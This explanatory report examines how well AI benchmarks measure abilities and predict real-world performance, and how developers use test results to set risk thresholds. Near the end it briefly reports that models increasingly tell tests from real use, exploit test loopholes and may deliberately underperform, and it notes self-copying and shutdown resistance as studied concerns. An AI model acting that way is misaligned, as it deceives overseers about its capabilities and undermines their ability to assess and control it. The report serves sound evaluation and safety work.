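To measure an ability, the researchers keep only the items that demand at least as much of it as of any other ability. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand, and the model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should succeed on about half of the items at that level and on a larger share of easier ones.

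This ability is less sensitive to the mix of questions than an average score. Llama got 62% of the selected science items right. If the researchers had repeated the level 5 items 500 times, Llama's average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would have stayed the same. Adding a new model doesn't change the scale either, whereas new results on the ECI can shift the values of older models.

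In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) is given an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the demand on every ability except the second, where it has 2 and the item requires 4. The method therefore predicts that the model will fail and identifies the second ability as the reason.

Comparing averages would instead predict success, because the model's abilities average 2.25 and the item's demands average 1.25. The model's surplus in the third ability doesn't help, much as a large vocabulary doesn't help with long division. If a developer raised the second ability to 4, the model would have about an even chance of success, because an ability is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time.

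The researchers made their actual predictions with a more flexible method than this comparison. For each of 15 language models, they trained a statistical program on the 19 ratings of each item and whether the model got it right. They then measured how often the program would give a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%.

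The program scored 84% on new items from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks it had never seen, and 75% on whole benchmarks it had never seen. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 79% on new ones, and it took 300 hours of computing per model instead of a few seconds. A model's average score can't distinguish between items, because it gives every item the same chance of success.

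The drop to 75% is a limitation because a user's own tasks are likely to resemble a new benchmark more than a familiar one. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which are now the models people most want to predict. The most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of all the items right. Even at level 5, the best models succeeded fairly often, so the estimates of their highest abilities are partly extrapolated. A version for current models would need many harder items.

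The result also depends on the rubrics, which their writers could have divided differently, and on how a language model interprets them. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method, acknowledges that it may be circular to have one language model rate the questions that test others. It replies that the rater only applies rules written by human experts. This is reasonable as long as people keep checking the ratings, especially on hard items, where the rater may not understand what a solution involves.

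### Whether one number is enough

The main argument for a single number is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and only a little lower, 0.68, between different types. If a mathematics test ranks models in nearly the same order as a programming test, combining them into a single scale loses little information.

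However, Epoch AI cautions that comparing models from different years raises the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. For example, suppose that half the models come from 2023 and half from 2026, and that every new model beats every old one on every test. Even if a model's rank on one test were unrelated to its rank on another within each year, the rank correlation between any two tests would be about 0.75, slightly more than Epoch's median.

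A correlation of 0.73 could reflect a strong common ability or only general progress. The explanation probably lies between the two, since a company's large model usually beats its own small one at almost everything. The distinction hardly matters for charting progress over the years, but it matters a lot to someone choosing between two leading models released in the same month.

Studies disagree on how many separate abilities underlie benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large factor and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second factor, typically Anthropic's Claude models, were good at acting as agents but weak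 at vision and mathematics.

Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench. These were exceptions to a generally good fit, but the overall ranking could still mislead a buyer with one particular use in mind.

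The correlations could also come from how developers train their models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the computer scientist François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. A developer who trains a model on mathematics, code and science at once will raise all three scores, even if the three skills are largely unrelated inside the model. The common factor would then partly measure how much effort the developer put into what benchmarks cover, and it might not extend to work that benchmarks leave out.

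The case for a single number is weakest when the scale includes people. Most people can solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, but skilled people from other fields got only 34% on GPQA. Many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. Under Epoch's formula, anyone who scores above 50% on a test has a capability above the test's difficulty. The people's scores therefore imply that ARC-AGI is easier than GPQA, but those models' scores imply the reverse. One scale can't fit both, so a single number has to misrepresent either the people or the models.

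Scores that express AI progress as a share of human ability have the same problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's skills. A model that scores 60% may be far above that adult in some abilities and close to zero in others, so it is not comparable to a person who is 60% educated.

Prunty and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They profiled six AI systems and found that performance varied more between abilities than between model families, so the models had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. If that holds generally, a single number can rank models against each other quite well, but it would be a poor guide to how any of them compares with a person, whose strengths and weaknesses are different. Six systems are too few to settle the matter, but this explanation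 fits both the high correlations and the strange failures.

Epoch itself has moved some way towards profiles, and now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can score 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, which means its mathematics results are typical of a model at 160 but its other results are weaker. The cybersecurity index also includes many tests that don't count towards the general one. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get a low general score even if they are very capable in their own field. A model built for hacking could therefore look unremarkable on the general index, so anyone assessing its danger would need the cybersecurity score.

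## Whether test scores predict performance in real work

Even an index or profile that combines hundreds of test results may not show whether a model with better results does better work. To find out, researchers have to compare models' scores with what happens when people use the same models. Such comparisons are rare, and benchmark creators seldom attempt them.

### What benchmark makers check

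For their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then picked the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed list of questions about each. These are some of the results:

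| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to test | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

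Of the definitions, 47.8% were of contested terms such as "harmlessness," which have several possible definitions or no clear one. The figure for construct validity is generous because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured what users want. A comparison with a more realistic setting is the closest thing in the table to a check of predictive validity, and more than two-thirds of the articles lacked one.

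Two reviewers independently read each of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Any single percentage could therefore be off by several points, especially on questions that called for judgement, such as those about contested definitions. But the reviewers would have to be much less reliable than this for the true figure behind the 16% to be a majority.

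The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. It also ends before the recent wave of tests that imitate paid work.

### Medical advice and the person in the loop

Andrew Bean, who led the review, also led a trial in medicine, where people often cite licensing exams as evidence that a model is competent. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a scenario about falling ill at home, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

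The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

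Some of the loss occurred because users left out information. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when the models had the full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

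People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People's final answers listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. An exam question avoids both problems, because its writer has decided which symptoms to include and the examiner marks the model's own answer.

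The researchers also checked whether existing tests could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's scores with its users' results in each scenario. The scores and the users' results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

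The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because some scenarios had very few matching questions, such as six for tinnitus. If a model's true score is 80%, a six-question test has a standard error of about 16 points, which could hide a moderate correlation.

Simulated patients were not much better predictors of how real people performed. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge and consult the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. In scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing an action, real people scored only about two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to real people's scores.

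Medical training does not necessarily help people use a model well. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024) summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning compared with their usual resources.

All the models in the Oxford trial are now old, and the participants weren't ill. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, and people may describe their own pain more carefully than pain they have read about in a paragraph. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. That uncertainty is reasonable, because the models in the trial already answered exam questions well enough that most of the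 failures had other causes.

### Missing context in software development

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

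In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. These results are compatible because the benchmark tests whether a model can fix a bug at all, while the trial tested whether a model saves time for someone who may already know where the bug is. A developer with five years on a project also knows conventions and past decisions that no bug report mentions, and it takes time to explain them to a model or correct code that ignores them.

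The slowdown was measured with tools that are now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither difference is statistically significant.

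METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than this, because its method now misses much of the benefit. Many developers did not want to do half their tasks without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

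An outside analysis of the same data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. If the tasks developers held back resemble that second group, as seems likely, including them would have raised the average speed-up.

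The two trials together suggest that the gap between test scores and usefulness narrowed during 2025, but they can't show by how much.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

In an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to accept a programmer's bug fix. SWE-bench uses automatic tests instead. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

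About 56% of the models' attempts at these tasks passed the tests, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 21%. That comparison is too harsh on the models, because maintainers also disagree with each other. When METR gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%. Dividing the models' acceptance rate by 0.68 raises it to about 31%. METR's estimate of the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate, averaged over the five models, then falls from 35 percentage points to 24, with a standard error of 2.7.

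The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem. Good style is hard to check automatically, which is presumably why the benchmark leaves it out. This also affects comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 of the 95 tasks and GPT-5 on 61, but METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality.

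METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the maintainers comment. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The study therefore shows how well a test score predicts whether a patch is acceptable when the model has no such help. Its newest model dates from 2025.

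METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A review of 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. But 27 tasks are too few to rule out a much higher rate, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many unfair tests. Some of the failed patches may therefore have been acceptable, which would make the true gap somewhat smaller.

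### Tests that imitate paid work

Several newer benchmarks are designed to resemble real work more closely. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built one of these, *GDPval*, by asking professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn typical pieces of their work into tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The researchers concluded that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of the finished work.

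In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested models on projects from the freelance market. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. A reader who saw only GDPval might have expected models to take over much office work soon, but *Remote Labor Index* suggested that they could rarely complete a paid project.

The difference comes largely from the tasks. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total (about 25 hours each), according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Many involve architecture, video animation or game development, so the model has to produce files that chatbots rarely handle. Three evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work and decide by majority whether it meets that standard. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, so the low scores probably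 don't come from inconsistent grading.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covers a broader range of work. Its tasks are projects that had taken experts days or weeks, from 55 fields such as law, manufacturing and agriculture. The model works for up to five hours on a virtual computer with the relevant software, and in most cases a program checks the result.

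The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, including 38.1% of those in the easiest tier and none in the hardest. It had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of work done through typed commands. Having to operate graphical software can't explain most of the drop, because the system scored 23.3% on a subset of 105 tasks that are also suited to typed commands.

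Missing knowledge of the field probably explains more of the gap. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of another system, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and traced about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for graphical software, but models tended to write their own scripts instead of using the program a professional would choose. Clients assume that an architect already knows how architects work, so they leave out information that a test question would usually include.

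Even this benchmark leaves out work that is hard to grade. Its creators reject a task such as "design a role-playing game with monsters", because nobody could check the result objectively, but would accept a task to reproduce an existing game. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect models with higher scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, to be more useful. But they argue that the tasks are so clearly defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean a model could do a whole job.

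How often AI succeeds at real work also depends on the quality required. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the models reached 7 on a nine-point scale (usable without edits) in roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9 ("superior") never exceeded 50%. A company that needs acceptable product descriptions and one that needs excellent legal drafting could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same study.

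### How fast the gap is closing

Scores on all these task sets have risen quickly:

| Task set | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (Fable 5, mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (January 2026) | 43.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) | 38.2% (Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026) |

*APEX-Agents* (2026) uses long tasks created by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Its later score comes from Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3%.

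Some apparent progress comes from changes to the tests. Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, at 45.9%, but the new version has only 122 public tasks. Opus 5.5 rose from 38.2% in Snorkel AI's earlier results to 43.4% on v1.1, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 34.2% to 42.6%. Comparing 45.9% with the original 24.0% would credit the models with some of the effect of the new version. Contamination is also possible because the tasks are public.

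The task sets rank the leading models much less consistently. Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, 16.1% against 6.3%. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% and Fable 5 scored 22.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with about 150 tasks. Differences in the software around the models may explain part of this. Still, if one test that imitates paid work predicts another this loosely, an employer can't rely on either to identify the better of two leading models for a particular office.

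### Rare errors and the cost of checking

A score gives the same weight to every failure on similar tasks, but at work some failures cost far more than others. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, and a model has a probability p of producing usable work. Instructing the model and checking its work takes c hours. There is also a probability q that a serious error gets through the check and later costs L hours. If the person redoes the job whenever the model visibly fails, the average time saved is

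pT − c − qL.

Projects in the Remote Labor Index take a person 25 hours on average, and Fable 5 succeeds on 16.1% of them. Trying the model first would therefore save about four hours per project on average, before subtracting the time spent instructing it and checking its work. If that took one hour, the net saving would be three hours, even though the model usually failed. The real saving would probably be smaller, because models are likely to succeed more often on shorter projects. A low score can therefore understate how useful a model is when its mistakes are easy to spot.

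The result changes if mistakes are hard to spot. With the same figures, a 1% chance of an error that wastes 300 hours would cancel all the time saved. The Oxford medical trial included a failure of this kind. Two people sent a model very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. An average score counts the second answer as one mistake, the same as sending somebody with a cold to the doctor.

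Partly finished work also complicates the calculation. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, the best system fully completed 38.1% of the tasks but earned 64.7% of the available credit. A professional might be able to repair some of the incomplete results faster than they could redo the work. Most of the tasks score zero if the result fails a basic requirement, such as that a cutting tool never collides with the part. That rule makes sense for a machine running unattended, but it may hide how close the work was to being useful to someone who could correct it.

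A poor set-up can also hide a model's ability. In the Berkeley results, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex and 20.5% in another program, OpenClaw. An employer who tried only Codex would have seen the model complete about a third as many tasks as it could. Differences between programs were usually much smaller, and Sun and colleagues found that among well-engineered systems the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of program.

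### What a proper test would need

Most of this evidence shows that success rates fall when a test becomes more like real work. But if every model's score fell by the same amount, the less realistic test would still identify the best model for the work.

To measure predictive validity, researchers should choose the benchmark and record the scores before they see any outcomes. Someone who afterwards looks through 20 benchmarks unrelated to the outcomes can expect about one to appear to predict them at the usual 5% significance level. Bean and colleagues registered the plan for their experiment with people in advance, but added the tests of the models alone later.

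Judges should not know which model produced an outcome or what that model scored on the benchmark, and the benchmark's scoring should not determine any of the results. METR's study of patches meets most of these conditions. The models' attempts already existed, and the maintainers judged the work blind. But METR treated nearly all the patches that failed the tests as unacceptable, so part of the agreement between tests and maintainers came from that assumption. ADeLe's predictions about new items also leave open whether scores predict performance in real work, because those items came from benchmarks too.

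Researchers also need several models of clearly different strength. A worthless test would rank three models correctly by chance one time in six, but five models only one time in 120. Some of the models should come from the same period, so that general progress doesn't make a poor test look predictive.

Finally, the samples must be large enough to show differences between models. If people succeed 40% of the time with one model and 45% with another, researchers need about 1,500 responses per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A medical trial with six models would need about 9,000 responses, nearly four times as many as the Oxford researchers collected. Testing the same six models on exam questions requires no participants.

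## How developers and regulators use test results to set risk levels

A company must decide how carefully to release a new model before there is evidence about real outcomes. Many leading developers make this decision with capability thresholds. Each threshold has a written description of an ability, tests that should indicate whether a model has it, a procedure for deciding whether it does, and safeguards that the company must put in place if so. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

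### From a described ability to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each, OpenAI sees a plausible path from the model to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An area also has to be measurable, so an ability can be missing from the main list because nobody knows how to test for it yet. OpenAI keeps a separate list of abilities that need more study, such as a model's capacity to copy itself and resist shutdown.

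OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds for each area. A model at the High threshold "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one at the Critical threshold "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

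OpenAI's staff test whether a model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. An internal group of company leaders recommends what safeguards the model needs, executives accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. If the model is rated High, the company has to protect it against theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. If it is rated Critical, the company has to stop developing it until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

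No fixed score decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that the framework doesn't describe the tests in detail. Without a fixed score, OpenAI can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't tell from a table of scores whether OpenAI should have called a model High.

OpenAI may soon reword its definition of Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the rules was on the way, but two weeks later OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition.

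### Whose education the thresholds describe

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Version 3.3 of its policy reworded CB-2, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The earlier wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. This looks like a higher threshold, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace a leading specialist.

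Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce it. In April 2026 the company added lower levels, meant to identify less extreme risks sooner.

| Threshold | Ability | People in the description |
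|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Help that enables someone "to create known biological or chemical threats" | A novice with "a basic relevant technical background" |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | Enabling the development of "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or making a threat with no human involved | An expert, or nobody |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree |
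| Anthropic, CB-2 | Standing in for top specialists in developing novel weapons | The specialists whom the model could replace |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Power to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | The people whom the model influences |

When a risk threshold mentions an education level, it often means that of the person getting help. "PhD-level" describes the questions a model can answer, whereas OpenAI's High threshold concerns what someone with basic training could make with the model's help. That person has to ask the right questions, recognise which parts of the reply matter and do the laboratory work. In the Oxford medical trial, people who consulted a model were much worse at naming a relevant condition than the model was alone. Similarly, a model could score well above PhD level on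 GPQA and still fall short of the High threshold. In principle, a model with mediocre exam results could cross it if it were very good at identifying beginners' mistakes.

The High threshold also compares the model's help with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT. A new model could cross it without being any more useful to a novice than last year's model, as long as both were much better than a 2021 search engine. A trial that compares the same new model with today's internet, which includes other chatbots, could find little uplift.

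Some thresholds compare the model itself with a person. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI research if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. The new wording of CB-2 makes a similar comparison, whereas the old wording described the team that received the model's help. Anyone comparing a benchmark's human label with a threshold has to check whether the threshold describes the model or the people it helps.

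### Why a failed test can say more than a passed one

Suppose a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen needs help fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong, and evaluators give a model a multiple-choice test on such problems. If the model does badly despite good prompts and tools, it probably can't guide the novice through the whole job, because it lacks an ability the job requires. If it does well, it has one of the many abilities required, but the evaluators still don't know whether it has the others.

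Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Say the evaluators start with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous in this way. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. A harmless one would pass 60% of the time, because the test is easier than the real task. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4%.

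If it passes, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%.

Failing the test lowers the estimated probability that a model is dangerous by a factor of about seven, while passing raises it by a factor of only one and a half. Once the test is saturated, harmless models pass as reliably as dangerous ones, so a pass leaves the estimate unchanged at about 10%. Models also no longer fail, so the test can't lower the estimate.

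Failing a test that is easier than the harmful task is evidence that a model can't do the task, but passing it doesn't show that the model can. With a very hard test, success is more informative than failure. A model that breaks into a well-protected computer system by itself has clearly shown that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't establish that it would fail against an easier target or with another week to try. Evaluators who want to rule out a danger should therefore start with easy tests, and those who want to confirm one need a test close to the harmful task.

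### Decisions made before the evidence was complete

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a web browser and other software by itself. The company treated it as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5 the next month. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

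Adding safeguards before a danger is confirmed makes sense when the possible harm is very large. If there is a 1% chance that an unprotected model leads to $200 billion of damage, and safeguards would reduce that chance by a tenth, they would prevent $200 million of damage on average. A company can therefore justify safeguards without showing that the danger is likely, but it needs some estimate of the chance, and "we cannot rule it out" could mean anything from one in three to one in a million.

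The same sequence began in cybersecurity on 7 August 2026, with the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra's cyber capability was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and used automated monitors to check Astra's reasoning for risky actions during training and testing.

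On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

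Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known flaws. The score couldn't show whether Astra had reached the threshold, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and OpenAI suspected that some of the test material was in the model's training data. So the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT‑5.6 Sol while writing far less, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

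The strongest evidence came from experts who tested Astra on real software. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web page. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-protected operating system. These results are close to the ability described in the threshold, but one browser and one operating system are fewer than the "many" critical systems in the definition, so OpenAI had to make a judgement and chose the cautious option.

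OpenAI began to release Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. At that point the decision depended on tests of the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of harmful cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, if an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses automated filters and monitors that can interrupt a conversation.

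Anthropic has recently based some of its decisions on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model in May, concludes that the model doesn't go beyond the capabilities of the company's most capable model. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already assessed as very low. Such comparisons save a lot of work, and they are reasonable if the stronger model is stronger at everything dangerous. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one thing, as the differences between general and specialised indices show. Any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model also carries over to the assessment of the weaker one.

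### What weakens a failed test

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to help it succeed. They can give it suitable tools, worked examples, more time and several attempts, and they can test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model with that training may score low only because it declined to answer. OpenAI's published results for Astra come from the version with expanded access for cybersecurity work, because the version for ordinary users would have looked less capable.

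If testers do a poor job of eliciting a model's abilities, a failed test can be much weaker evidence that the model is safe. In the invented example above, a dangerous model fails the test 5% of the time. If clumsy prompts raised that to 30%, and harmless models still failed 40% of the time, a failure would lower the chance of danger from 10% to only about 8%. The set-up can change real results a lot too. GPT-5.4 got very different scores on Agents' Last Exam when it was run in two different programs.

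Testers have to consider what other people could later get the model to do. A criminal group might spend months on prompts and software for one purpose, while the developer's testers may have had two weeks. Someone may also invent a better tool after the release. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can repeat the tests and add safeguards. A developer that has published the model for download can't take it back, so it needs a wider margin between the test results and the threshold.

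Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, OpenAI's framework requires the company to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume the highest result the model could plausibly have achieved. The rule is sensible, but it only helps if somebody notices the underperformance.

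### When the easy tests run out

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model's ability to do AI research by itself called for the next level of protection, ASL-4. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis posted online, the benchmarks for ruling this out were becoming saturated, or too easy for the model. In one task, the model had to make a program run faster, and it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. The threshold for the task was 100-fold, and a 300-fold speed-up represented about 40 hours of an expert's work.

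After a result like this, the task can no longer be used as evidence that a model can't do a researcher's job. The result doesn't prove that the model can, because the job includes many things besides making programs faster. According to the same account, Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The employees also work for the company that wants to release the model, but they had used it for real research, which no benchmark reproduces.

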